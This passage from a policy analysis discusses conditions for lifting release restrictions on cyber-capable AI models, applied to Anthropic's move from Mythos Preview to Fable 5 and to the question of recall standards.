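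A restriction can become pointless if a rival releases a similar model. The UK AI Security Institute found that open-weight models trailed closed ones by four to seven months on cyber tasks. If the gap is the same for a model like Mythos Preview, a substitute might be expected between August and November 2026. Lifting a restriction when a rival releases a similar model can start a race, because the least cautious developer ends the restriction for everyone else. The decider should therefore test whether the rival's model performs the same tasks and consider whether a second source would make attacks cheaper or more common.

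A review date only commits the decision-maker to reconsidering the restriction. That is appropriate when nobody yet knows what would make the model safe enough, but without a default outcome, the reviews could continue indefinitely. Mokrosinska's warning about exceptions also applies here, because each renewal makes the next one seem more normal.

### From Mythos Preview to Fable 5

Anthropic announced the restriction on Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 and released Fable 5, a model of the same class, to the public nine weeks later. The table shows which of the possible conditions had been met by then.

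| Condition | Position at the release on 9 June |
|---|---|
| A deadline had passed | No, because Anthropic had not set one for general release |
| Maintainers had patched the flaws | No, because they had patched only 629 of the reported open-source flaws even by November |
| A rival offered the same ability | No, by Anthropic's account, which rated Mythos 5 above every other model at finding and exploiting flaws |
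| Safeguards were strong enough | Yes, in Anthropic's judgement |

In the month before the launch, Anthropic moved staff from other teams to double the number of people working on cyber safeguards. Its defences included training the model to decline dangerous requests, using classifiers to block them, and later analysing how people used the model. As far as Anthropic knew, nobody had found a universal jailbreak of Fable 5 by 30 June.

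The dangerous abilities remained restricted after the release. Mythos Preview never went on general sale, and Mythos 5 went only to trusted partners. Anthropic had narrowed the restriction from a whole model to certain tasks and given the public access to the rest. In October it narrowed the restriction again by allowing approved organisations to do penetration testing, a step it had tied to better ways of identifying trustworthy users.

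Anthropic decided for itself that Fable 5's safeguards were good enough, and three days after the release the government treated a gap in them as grounds for a recall. Neither had published a standard for how frequent or severe safeguard failures had to be to require a recall. With such a standard, outsiders could have compared the Amazon finding with a threshold set before the dispute.
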